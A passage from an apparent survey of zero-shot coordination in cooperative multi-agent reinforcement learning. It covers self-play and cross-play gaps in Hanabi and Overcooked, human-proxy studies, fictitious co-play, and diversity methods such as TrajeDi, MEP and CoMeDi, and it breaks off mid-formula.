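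The average cross-play score rose to 17.65 when the network also had to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The agents were paired in training as before. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prediction task encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards. The self-play score hardly changed, at 24.09, so a designer who looked only at that score would have missed the improvement. Much of the remaining gap came from a single agent, and leaving it out raised the cross-play average to 21.09. Hu and colleagues' own method, other-play, brought further gains.

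By 2025, ordinary self-play could almost close the gap with one change of setting. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, increased the entropy bonus, a term in training that favours policies with more random choices. In the two-lever game, a bonus with weight α changes agent 1's gradient to

p(1 − p) × (2q − 1 − αx).

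The new term pulls the logit back towards zero. If α is above 1/2, this pull is stronger than the tendency to follow the partner, and the even split becomes stable. All runs then reach the same policy, although in this game that policy only chooses between the two actions at random.

The method is more useful when the task has an option that needs no agreement. Forkel and colleagues describe a game with three actions. The pair earns 2 if both agents choose the first action or both choose the second, -2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. With a small bonus, each run settles on one of the first two actions, and agents paired across runs average 0 if the runs split evenly between those actions. Once the bonus's weight passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run prefers the third action. After training, the researchers have each agent always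 take its most probable action, so every pair earns 1.

In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a bonus weight of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.45 in cross-play, where the previous record was 24.30. The effect was larger with more players. In four-player games, for example, cross-play rose from 0.31 to 24.10. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the weight was so high that agents could no longer learn to play well.

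### Agents that agree with each other but not with people

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a near-perfect cross-play score in Hanabi means that agents are ready for human partners. They used two kinds of stand-in for people. One was a pair of human proxies from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025). The other was the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows written conventions used by human players.

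Dizdarević and colleagues built their two-player proxies from 101,096 games on the website hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict people's moves, then improved them with self-play while penalising departures from humanlike play. In games kept out of training, the proxies' top choice matched the person's actual move 63 percent of the time. All the recorded players used a family of strategies called the H-group conventions, so the proxies represent one community of players rather than people in general. Dizdarević and colleagues left direct comparison with human partners to future work.

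These are average scores from Chirra and colleagues:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, low entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play, high entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Hybrid of self-play and a program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

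The agents with the best cross-play score did worst with the human proxies, though they trailed the low-bonus agents only slightly, within the margin of error. The larger entropy bonus had made them compatible with each other without making them any more compatible with humanlike play.

Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, was given the rules of the game and told to prepare for independently made partners. The programs it wrote were weaker in self-play but did far better with both stand-ins. The hybrid began with a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written from a description of the H-group's basic conventions. The researchers then trained a network in self-play while encouraging it to choose the program's moves. The hybrid's high score with the Will-Hanabi bot measures how well it follows a known convention, because the bot was using the same one.

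Runs of one algorithm can agree for reasons that an outside partner doesn't share. If the software starts every agent in the two-lever game with a slight bias toward the left lever, every run will settle on left and cross-play will be perfect. But an outside partner who pulls the right lever will earn nothing with any of these agents.

Hu and colleagues had already tested a self-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. The agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents whose training differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. With people it averaged 9.15, even though pairs that lost all their lives, as happened in 85 percent of games, kept their points.

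Cross-play between runs is better evidence about how agents from separate teams would play together if the teams used the same algorithm. Wolski and colleagues varied details such as network depth and learning-rate schedule to imitate choices independent programmers might make. They trained eight agents with each of 22 versions of other-play in Yokai, then discarded the 11 versions with poor self-play. The remaining agents averaged 4.89 when paired within a version and 4.85 when paired across versions. The test covered one game and one training method, and a single team wrote all the versions.

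A small gap can also mean that agents are not yet skilled enough for their conventions to matter. *Nocturne* (2022), a driving simulator, put cars from two training runs on the same roads and found no sign of incompatible conventions. But the cars still failed often in scenes that required interaction, and according to the paper, incompatible conventions might appear as the agents improve.

### Overcooked with human partners

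Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents with people in 2019, in the five Overcooked kitchens. They first recorded games between pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. After removing games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

The researchers randomly split each kitchen's games into two halves and trained an imitation model on each half using behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. One model was available as a training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in testing. Because the models sometimes got stuck, the researchers had them take a random action after three steps in the same place. When paired with copies of themselves, most of the models scored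 about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The study compared five kinds of agent:

- an agent trained in self-play with PPO
- an agent from population-based training, in which three agents learn together and the algorithm repeatedly replaces the worst with an altered copy of the best
- the planner that assumes a near-optimal partner
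- an agent trained with the first imitation model as its partner
- that imitation model itself, with no further training

The agent with a human model usually began training in self-play and gradually switched to training with the model. Otherwise it tended to let its partner do all the work. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the human proxy to estimate how much a well-prepared partner could earn with the proxy.

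In simulation, the agents from self-play and population-based training excelled with their usual partners. Their scores fell sharply when they were paired with the human proxy, and they struggled to match the simple imitation model. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of this drop, since the agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher. In all five kitchens, the agent trained with the other human model came closer to that higher score than the self-play and population-trained agents did.

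Population-based training did not solve the problem, perhaps because its three agents learned together and could settle on a shared convention, as a pair does in self-play.

The planner ran in only two kitchens. Its results with the proxy improved greatly when it was given the proxy's exact policy, but were much worse when it was given the other human model, because the pair often got stuck in loops. All agents in the planning tests acted without randomness, so nothing broke the loops.

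Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people to play in all five kitchens. Each person played with only one of three agents, which were trained by self-play, by population-based training or with the human model. The agent trained with the human model earned more than both of the others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage across all kitchens was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and p < 0.01 against population-based training).

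The pattern was weaker than in simulation. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With all the games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was in the way. People learned to move aside, which the proxy could not do. The human model also matched real people less closely than it matched the proxy, which was built from the same set of recorded games.

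Some failures looked like a clash of conventions. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected both players to move in one direction around the loop for a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so agent and person kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with a human model often followed the person's choice of route. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while people filled the bottom one.

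These observations do not fully separate the effects of conventions from those of unfamiliar states, because training with the more erratic human model also exposed the agent to more situations.

A similar approach worked in Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent with an imitation model based on a public set of 1,858 two-player games. The agent averaged 19.41 with their human proxies, compared with 10.16 for a self-play agent and 2.12 for the imitation model alone. The self-play figure comes from a single training run, so it doesn't measure how much such agents vary.

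### Drivers trained on different national rules

Incompatible conventions can also come from designers' choice of training data. In a 2025 driving experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both models then controlled cars on a simulated two-lane road as an ambulance approached from behind. Each used a vision model's text description of the scene to choose an action, such as moving to the right lane.

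The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs. Two drivers without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40.

Each specialised model had copied its rule from written examples instead of learning it by adapting to a partner, as agents do in self-play. The experiment therefore shows what happens when conventions clash, but not how self-play creates them. In a cross-play matrix, its result would be the entry for an American driver paired with an Indian one. The comparison pair had no specialised training, so the test lacked the diagonal entries, which pair two American drivers or two Indian drivers. Those entries would show how much of the failure came from mixing the rules and how much from the fine-tuning itself.

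*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between a policy and its surroundings. A policy trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in a simulated Boston scene. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. With a version of the policy adapted to Boston, all four cars in the same scene kept right and reached their destinations.

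## Fictitious co-play: a partner population from independent training runs

Agents from separate self-play runs do badly together when the runs have settled on incompatible conventions. These differences can be useful in training, because an agent that practises with partners from many runs has to cope with all of their conventions. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious co-play, a training method based on this idea.

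### Two stages of training

1. **Build the partner population.** Train N agents in self-play, each in its own run. The runs differ only in the random seed. At regular intervals, save a frozen copy of each agent, called a checkpoint.
2. **Train the cooperator.** Start a new agent. In each episode, pair it with a checkpoint drawn at random from the population, and update only the new agent.

Strouse and colleagues used 32 runs of a billion steps each and saved a checkpoint every ten million steps. From the 100 checkpoints in each run they kept three: the untrained network, the final agent, and the one whose score was closest to half the final agent's. This gave a population of 96 partners. If π(i, c) is checkpoint c from run i, training looks for the policy π that maximises

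(1/96) × the sum of J(π, π(i, c)) over all i and c.

The cooperator is therefore a best response to the population. Its network has a memory, which it needs to tell its partners apart during an episode.

Training runs with different random seeds are meant to produce different conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found different conventions in the Coordination Ring kitchen among agents from independent self-play runs. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some agents preferred to go up and start a clockwise circuit, while others preferred to go right and start an anticlockwise one. These agents had trained across many kitchens, not just this one.

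Checkpoints are meant to provide partners with different levels of skill. An untrained network acts almost at random, and a half-trained one gets about half the reward of the final agent. Using these checkpoints requires no extra partner training, since every run already passes through these stages.

The name comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which an agent trains against past versions of its opponents. This keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat old strategies as it learns to beat new ones.

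### Separate runs and frozen partners

A designer could instead train all 32 agents together and pair them at random, which Strouse and colleagues call population play. The trouble is that agents who learn together adapt to each other. Suppose four agents in the two-lever game start by pulling left with probabilities 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and each meets the other three equally often. An agent that pulls left with probability p has the gradient

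p(1 − p) × (2m − 1),

where m is the average probability of left among its partners. For these four agents, m lies between 0.53 and 0.7, so all of them shift towards left and the right-lever convention disappears. If each agent had trained only with copies of itself, the first three would have settled on left and the fourth on right.

Freezing the partners preserves that variety in the second stage. If the right-lever agent kept learning while it played with a cooperator that favoured left, it would soon pull left too. With frozen partners, the cooperator must do all the adapting, as it will with a stranger whose policy it cannot change. Freezing also makes the learning problem easier, because a partner with a fixed policy is part of the environment, though it can still react to events within an episode.

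Freezing the partners also has a drawback. Sriraman and colleagues point out that a cooperator trained with partners committed to one convention learns to follow that convention, however poor, because none of its training partners would have switched to a better one.

Hu and colleagues reported in 2020 that training a population together had not produced high cross-play scores in Hanabi, but their detailed results are more mixed. They trained two populations of four agents each. Agents averaged about 23.5 points with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. Ordinary self-play agents had averaged only 2.52 in cross-play, but the two experiments are not directly comparable because the self-play agents had more varied networks.

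When Hu and colleagues examined how the agents played, they found that the two populations used colour hints in very different ways and that both were hard for a person to play with. Each population resembled a single self-play run in that its members shared a private code. Scores across the populations stayed high because the agents seldom gave colour hints. Hu and colleagues did not train a separate cooperator with either population, so their result is evidence about co-trained agents and not a test of fictitious co-play.

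### Tests with simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues compared their cooperator with agents trained by self-play, by population play with 32 agents, and by Carroll and colleagues' method of training with an imitation model of human players. All four used the same learning algorithm and network design. Strouse and colleagues tested them in the five standard Overcooked kitchens, rebuilt with tomatoes in place of onions, and each agent learned to play in all five.

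The researchers recorded five games between people in each kitchen and, like Carroll and colleagues, trained the imitation model and the human proxy on separate halves of the data. They then tested every agent with three groups of held-out partners:

- the human proxy
- 60 self-play agents from new seeds, with four network designs and three levels of training
- five untrained agents

Each pair played ten episodes of 540 steps in every kitchen. The agent from fictitious co-play delivered more soups than any of the other three agents with every group of partners. With the human proxy, its team averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, more than the team of the agent trained with the other human model.

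Two features of the tests favoured fictitious co-play. The imitation models learned from little data and played poorly in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, so the agent trained with one had a weak partner. The self-play and untrained test partners also came from much the same process as the cooperator's training partners. The result with the human proxy is the most informative of the three because the training population contained nothing like the proxy.

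### What the past checkpoints contribute

To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained three other versions of the cooperator. One met only the fully trained agents from the 32 runs. Another kept the past checkpoints and also met partners with different network designs, which varied in width and in whether they had a memory. The last had the varied designs but no past checkpoints. These are the average deliveries per episode:

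| Test partner | Full method | No past checkpoints | Varied designs added | Varied designs, no past checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Removing the past checkpoints cut deliveries with the human proxy by more than half. Population size does not explain the drop. In another test, a cooperator trained with 12 partners of mixed skill (all three checkpoints from each of four runs) averaged 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, more than the cooperator trained with 32 experts.

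The bottom row suggests why. In four of the kitchens, one cook can make and deliver a soup alone, yet the cooperator trained only with experts managed about one delivery per episode when paired with an untrained partner. It had apparently come to depend on a partner who always did a share of the work. Human players would expose the same weakness, since they spent much of their time standing still in these experiments.

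Training with a population of fully trained agents only partly relaxes the near-optimal-partner assumption. It drops the assumption that the partner follows one particular solution but keeps the assumption that the partner is good at the task. In the ablation, dropping the second assumption as well brought most of the benefit in these kitchens.

All four versions of the cooperator trained with partners from 32 seeds, so the ablation did not test how much the variety of conventions across seeds mattered. Strouse and colleagues also varied the number of runs, keeping three checkpoints from each. Deliveries with the human proxy rose from 8.4 with four runs to 9.1 with eight, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Larger populations made little further difference, with 10.4 deliveries for 64 runs and 10.8 for 128. The gain of 2.2 deliveries between four runs and 32 is not negligible, though it is smaller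 than the 5.9 from adding checkpoints. Some of the gain from more runs may come from a wider range of half-trained partners rather than from new conventions.

Checkpoints may also differ in their conventions, as well as in skill. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes both random seeds and training stages as ways to approximate the conventions of different partners. A half-trained agent might not yet have settled on one of two conventions, or might follow one that it later abandons.

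A more recent experiment suggests that checkpoints help less when test partners are competent but play differently. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained some cooperators with only the final agents from four self-play runs, and others with two earlier checkpoints from each run as well. The test partners were scripted programs with distinct strategies, such as always heading for the farthest meeting point. The extra checkpoints made no clear difference in any of the four tasks. In a task where two players must meet at the same landmark, the average reward was 1.01 without the checkpoints and 0.93 with them, a smaller difference than the variation between repetitions. The checkpoints differed in skill but followed the same strategies as the final agents.

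### A study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each kitchen, with agents trained by the different methods, in random order. Participants earned ten cents for every soup delivered. After every second episode, they reported which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

People paired with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than people paired with any of the other agents (p < 0.001 in each comparison), and they did at least as well as the other pairs in every kitchen. The version trained without past checkpoints again did much worse (p < 0.001), so training with partners of mixed skill was also important for playing with people.

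People's preferences followed the same pattern, but less decisively. They clearly preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the self-play agent (p < 0.001). They also preferred it to the agents from population play (p = 0.011) and from training with a human model (p = 0.047), though the last result was barely significant. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred one of the other agents.

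People preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), though they delivered about as many soups with each. The population-play agent's strong score is notable because the three agents that Carroll and colleagues trained together had been little better than self-play. Strouse and colleagues suggest that three agents may have been too few to maintain variety.

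Records of the games offer some evidence about conventions, though the researchers present this part of the analysis as exploratory. In kitchens with two pots, they measured how unevenly each player used the pots, from 0 for equal use to 1 for using only one. People averaged 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured a single pot. An agent that uses both pots could be following the person's lead, or it could have learned a flexible habit that suits most partners. The fictitious co-play agent also spent more of its time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which may mean it got in people's way less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved.

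### Conventions that the runs miss

A population built from seeds contains a convention only if self-play happens to find it. Suppose the convention arises in a fraction f of runs. The probability that all N independent runs miss it is

(1 − f)ᴺ.

If f is 5 percent and N is 32, this is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, so about 19 percent of such populations would lack the convention. Keeping three checkpoints per run triples the number of partners, but there are still only 32 chances to find it. The next table gives the probability of a miss for other cases, and the number of runs needed to find the convention with a probability of at least 95 percent:

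| Share of runs with the convention | Missing from 4 runs | Missing from 32 runs | Missing from 128 runs | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 0.01% | almost never | 11 |
| 5% | 81% | 19% | 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 96% | 72% | 28% | 299 |

If a task has 20 rare conventions, each arising in 5 percent of runs, a population from 32 runs would miss about four of them on average.

Teiletche and colleagues measured such gaps in their meeting task, which has four equally good landmarks. They trained five sets of four self-play agents and recorded where each agent met a copy of itself. On average, a set covered 2.8 of the four landmarks, and in one set all four agents chose the same one. Four runs that each picked a landmark at random would cover nearly the same number on average, 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7, although the researchers describe their result as a collapse. Independent runs can thus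 leave large gaps even if training favours no convention.

Training often favours one convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) analyses a game with two conventions, one easy to find and one hard. Agents that act at random earn the easy convention's reward in a quarter of games, but the hard convention's with probability 2^(−2k), where k depends on the game's length. For k = 3, this is one game in 64. Early training therefore reinforces the easy convention far more often, and standard algorithms typically settle on it. If f is close to zero for this reason, adding runs is a very slow remedy. A convention may also be more or less common among people than among self-play agents, since people may have learned it from each other rather than by trial and error.

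The cooperator gains little from learning a rare convention, even when the population contains it. If one run in 32 has the convention, the cooperator meets that run's checkpoints in about 3 percent of episodes, and the fully trained agent in only 1 percent. As a simplified case, suppose that 1/32 of partners follow the rare convention and the rest follow a common one. A cooperator that always assumes the common one earns the full reward with 31/32 of partners and nothing with the others. A cooperator that first checks which convention its partner follows loses a fraction c of the reward in every episode but succeeds with every partner.

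Checking raises the average only if c is less than 1/32. If reward builds up evenly over a 540-step episode, the check must take fewer than 17 steps. With strangers who are equally likely to follow either convention, checking would be worthwhile even if it took almost half the episode. Training on the population average can therefore produce a cooperator that ignores a convention it encountered many times in training.

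More runs do not solve this problem, because the convention's expected share of the population stays at f regardless of the population's size. This also limits what we can infer from scores levelling off after 32 runs. Going from 32 runs to 128 makes a 5 percent convention almost certain to appear, yet deliveries with the human proxy barely changed. Perhaps no such convention affected play with the proxy, or the cooperator trained with it too rarely to learn it. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

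Sriraman and colleagues correct the weights directly, using the cross-play matrix to group the partners by convention. For each training episode, they draw a convention uniformly at random and then a partner who follows it. In the example above, this would raise the share of the rare convention from 1/32 to 1/2. The correction assumes that strangers are equally likely to follow any of the conventions found, and it cannot add a convention that no training run produced. Finding such conventions takes a deliberate search, for instance by rewarding new partners for being incompatible with the existing ones.

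### A baseline in 2026

Fictitious co-play remains a standard point of comparison. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists it first among the ways to build a varied partner population. Newer methods also reuse parts of it. Zhang and colleagues build a population from six self-play agents with early, middle and late checkpoints, but they train both the partners and the cooperator across many generated kitchens. Their cooperator scored higher than one trained with fictitious co-play, both with people and in simulation.

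Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the action probabilities of eight partners differed in the same situations, where 0 means that all eight behave alike. Averaged over the five kitchens, partners from fictitious co-play scored 0.31, compared with 0.43 for partners from a method designed to find incompatible conventions. The measure counts any difference in behaviour, including differences that would not stop two agents from working together.

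The number of training runs in this baseline varies widely between papers. Strouse and colleagues used 32, but Teiletche and colleagues used four, with three checkpoints from each. Their version earned no reward with its worst test partner in both the meeting task and Overcooked. Four runs are likely to miss many conventions, so this result is weak evidence of how 32 would have performed. In Overcooked, the self-play agents also mostly loaded onions into pots and almost never served a soup, so the population lacked partners who could do the whole job.

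A larger version did better in Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, where two players land a simulated spacecraft, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The fictitious co-play agent trained with partners from 15 runs at three skill levels. It averaged 280.1 points with new partners made in the same way, but 232.6 with partners from three other training procedures. One of these three groups had humanlike reaction delays and was difficult for every agent. Without that group, the drop would still have been more than 20 points.

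It averaged 244.4 over all four groups of simulated partners, close to the 250.8 and 251.7 of the two other population methods in the study. The drop suggests that testing an agent with partners from new seeds of a familiar training procedure overstates how well it will do with other kinds of unfamiliar partners.

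## Building populations that contain incompatible conventions

Adding random seeds is a slow way to find a rare convention because nothing steers a new run away from the conventions earlier runs found. Several methods change the training objective to provide that steering. Some reward partners for behaving differently from each other, and others reward them for scoring badly together, which is a more direct sign that their conventions are incompatible.

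### Rewarding different behaviour

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced trajectory diversity, or TrajeDi, which compares the complete histories of play that agents produce. Let Pᵢ(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when agent i plays with a copy of itself, and let P̄(τ) be the average of these probabilities over all n agents. The population's diversity is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

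JSD = (1/n) × the sum of Pᵢ(τ) × log(Pᵢ(τ) / P̄(τ)) over all i and τ.

It is 0 if all agents produce the same trajectories equally often. It reaches its maximum, log n, if no two agents ever produce the same trajectory.

Lupu and colleagues train the partners π₁ to πₙ and the cooperator π_c at the same time. Training maximises

the sum of [J(π_c, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ)] over all i, plus J(π_c, π_c), plus α × JSD.

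The first return is the cooperator's return with partner i, and the other two are the partner's and the cooperator's self-play returns. The weight α sets how much diversity counts.

A trivial difference can push this measure to its maximum. Suppose two cooks follow the same policy, except that one always pauses on the first step. They never produce the same trajectory, so their divergence is log 2, the same as for two cooks who always circle the kitchen in opposite directions. TrajeDi therefore has a setting that makes the comparison more local. At one extreme, it compares whole trajectories. At the other, it compares actions one step at a time and averages over the episode, so the pause would count for only 1/400 of the maximum in a 400-step episode.

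Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi in a one-shot game where one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. The first and second rows both yield a reward of 1 with the first column. Each of the other eight rows yields 1 with a column of its own and at most 0.02 with any other column. An agent must be able to play either role.

With two partners in the population, the five returns in the objective can all equal 1 when one partner picks the first row, the other picks the second, and both pick the first column when they play the other role. The objective is then 5 + α log 2. Two partners who use, for example, the third and fifth rows are just as diverse, but no cooperator can match both, so the objective is 4 + α log 2.

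The researchers trained 50 such populations, each with its own cooperator. Cooperators from different populations earned the full point when paired, while those trained without the diversity term did only slightly better than chance. TrajeDi succeeded here by finding partners that behave differently but share a convention. It was meant to lead every cooperator to the same solution, and it did not collect incompatible solutions.

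In a longer study, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) tested TrajeDi in Hanabi. Cooperators trained with an ordinary pool of partners averaged 23.66 in cross-play, and adding TrajeDi raised this to 24.09. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, point out that the researchers had to change Hanabi's rules to make the computation feasible, so these scores can't be compared with scores from the standard game. Variants of the measure remain in use. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) combines a Jensen-Shannon bonus with intermediate checkpoints to build a population of 16 partners.

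### Rewarding an unpredictable population

Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) compares agents one situation at a time. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, first average the agents' action probabilities. If π̄(a | s) is the average probability of action a in situation s, the population entropy there is

PE(s) = −(the sum of π̄(a | s) × log π̄(a | s) over all actions a).

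In each episode, the algorithm picks one agent, pairs it with a copy of itself, and adds −α log π̄(a | s) to the reward at every step. This bonus is larger for actions that the population seldom takes. With α at 0.04, it is about 0.03 for an action with an average probability of 50 percent and 0.18 for one with an average probability of 1 percent.

Population entropy equals the agents' average individual entropy plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their action probabilities. It therefore rewards randomness within each agent as well as differences between agents. Suppose each of two agents meets a stranger in the corridor. If one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, their average policy is an even split, with an entropy of log 2. Two agents that each toss a coin to choose a side have the same average policy and population entropy, although they follow no convention.

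Zhao and colleagues began with a measure that does separate these cases. It adds the agents' average entropy to the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between pairs of agents, which measures how poorly one agent's action probabilities predict the other's actions. But this divergence is infinite for the two agents with opposite habits, which can destabilise training, and computing it requires comparing every pair. They proved that population entropy never exceeds the original measure, and used population entropy instead because it is bounded and takes less computation.

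In Counter Circuit, a bonus weight of 0.04 raised the population entropy from 0.988 to 1.791. Overcooked has six actions, so the maximum is log 6, or about 1.792. The average policy was therefore almost uniformly random, which is weak evidence that the agents had found different ways of working. Zhao and colleagues' recordings of a trained population show some of this randomness, such as a cook dropping an onion in an arbitrary place.

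Cooperators trained with these partners nevertheless scored higher with a human proxy, in all five kitchens, than cooperators trained with TrajeDi or fictitious co-play. With people recruited online, they had the highest average score of the methods tested, about the same as pairs of people. In Coordination Ring, the cooperator carried soup in either direction depending on where the person stood.

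These results do not isolate the effect of the population. The MEP cooperator also trained more often with difficult partners, and removing either this sampling or the entropy bonus lowered its score with the proxy. The fictitious co-play agent used for comparison had partners from ten runs, twice as many as MEP but far fewer than the 32 that Strouse and colleagues used.

### Different routes, one convention

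*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes two pairs of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. If the pairs swap a cook, both new pairs still deliver as many soups. A measure that compares only the agents' movements would count the two pairs as different, even though a cooperator that had learned one pair's convention would learn nothing new about conventions from the other.

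The same paper's game with an easy and a hard convention shows how this can mislead a search. Neither player sees the other's moves. Many move sequences earn the easy convention's reward, and players using any of them are compatible with each other, but only one convention earns the hard reward. A population can therefore look diverse even though every agent follows the easy convention. This typically happened with ADAP, which rewards differences in action probabilities.

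A drop in return when agents swap partners is stronger evidence of incompatibility than a difference in behavior. By the total variation bound, if a swap lowers the return by half the range of possible returns, the distance between the two trajectory distributions must be at least 0.5. Incompatible partners therefore always behave differently, but the converse need not hold.

### Rewarding incompatibility

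Suppose a designer has a set D of partners and wants to add a new one, π. A generic objective is to maximise

J(π, π) − α × max J(π, π′),

where the maximum runs over every partner π′ in D. The term J(π, π) is the new partner's self-play return, which should be high. J(π, π′) is its cross-play return with an existing partner, and the maximum selects the existing partner with whom it works best. The weight α sets how strongly training pushes the new partner away from those already in the set.

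An average over D would penalise duplicates too lightly. Suppose D contains nine partners who each pull a different lever in the ten-lever game. A copy of one of them would have an average cross-play return of 1/9 but a maximum of 1.

The game with two equal levers shows how the objective redirects training. Suppose D contains one partner, who always pulls left. If the new partner pulls left with probability p, its objective is

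p² + (1 − p)² − αp,

whose slope is 4p − 2 − α. With α = 0, this is ordinary self-play, and a run that starts above p = 1/2 settles on left. With α = 1, the dividing line moves to 3/4, so a run that starts at 0.6 now settles on right. If α is 2 or more, every run does.

A large weight can make the objective favour a poor convention. With α = 1, copying a partner who scores 1 gives an objective value of 0, so any convention that scores above 0 in self-play and 0 in cross-play ranks higher. A convention that scores 0.6 in self-play and 0 in cross-play would also rank above one that scores 1 and 0.5. A designer who wants near-optimal partners should therefore also check their self-play scores.

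*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) trains a whole population at once with an objective of this kind. Its method, LIPO, adds a term that encourages each agent to vary its behaviour within its own solution. LIPO found more solutions than earlier methods in several tasks with more than one goal. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, Charakorn and colleagues found that training with LIPO's populations made cooperators more robust. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025), training all the agents at once can make learning unstable.

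*Diverse Conventions* introduces CoMeDi, which instead adds partners one at a time and compares each with those already found. In the game with hidden moves, ordinary self-play first finds the easy convention. With α = 1, a second agent that follows the easy convention scores zero, because its cross-play return cancels its self-play return. The hard convention keeps its full value, and the second agent consistently learned it in ten repetitions.

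### How sabotage produces a false convention

An agent can also get a low cross-play score by recognising an unfamiliar partner and then refusing to cooperate. Consider three agents in a kitchen built around a loop:

- **A** travels clockwise.
- **B** also travels clockwise, but begins by leaving a dish on an unusual counter. If its partner picks up the dish, B works normally. If not, B stands in front of the remaining dishes until the episode ends.
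- **C** travels anticlockwise.

In this made-up example, the pairs deliver the following numbers of soups:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are only two ways around the loop, although the matrix appears to show three conventions. A and C fail because they keep blocking each other. A and B would deliver ten soups if B did not block the dishes on purpose. If the population contains only A and α is 1, the objective gives B and C the same score, 10 − 0.

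Researchers call B's opening signal a "handshake" and B's deliberate failure "sabotage". A cooperator that trains with B learns to answer a signal that a stranger is unlikely to give. Rebalancing the population can make this problem worse. If a designer groups partners by their cross-play scores and draws each group equally often, as Sriraman and colleagues do, B counts as a separate convention and takes up a third of training episodes.

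*Diverse Conventions* explains what the objective leaves out. Suppose we judge a population by how well its best-suited member does with a stranger, on average. Adding π raises this score by at least

p(π) × [J(π, π) − max J(π, π′)],

where p(π) is the probability that the stranger plays π. Maximising the difference in brackets ignores p(π), which is close to zero for an agent that sabotages most of its partners.

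### Mixed-play

Sabotage pays only if an agent can tell whether it is in self-play, where reward counts for it, or in cross-play, where reward counts against it. CoMeDi adds a third kind of episode, called mixed-play, to make the two harder to tell apart:

1. Choose a random step at which the first phase will end.
2. Until then, draw the players' actions at random from self-play or cross-play. Do not train on this part of the episode.
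3. From that step on, let the new policy π play both roles, and train it to earn as much reward as possible.

The full objective is to maximise

J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*) + β × J_M(π, π*),

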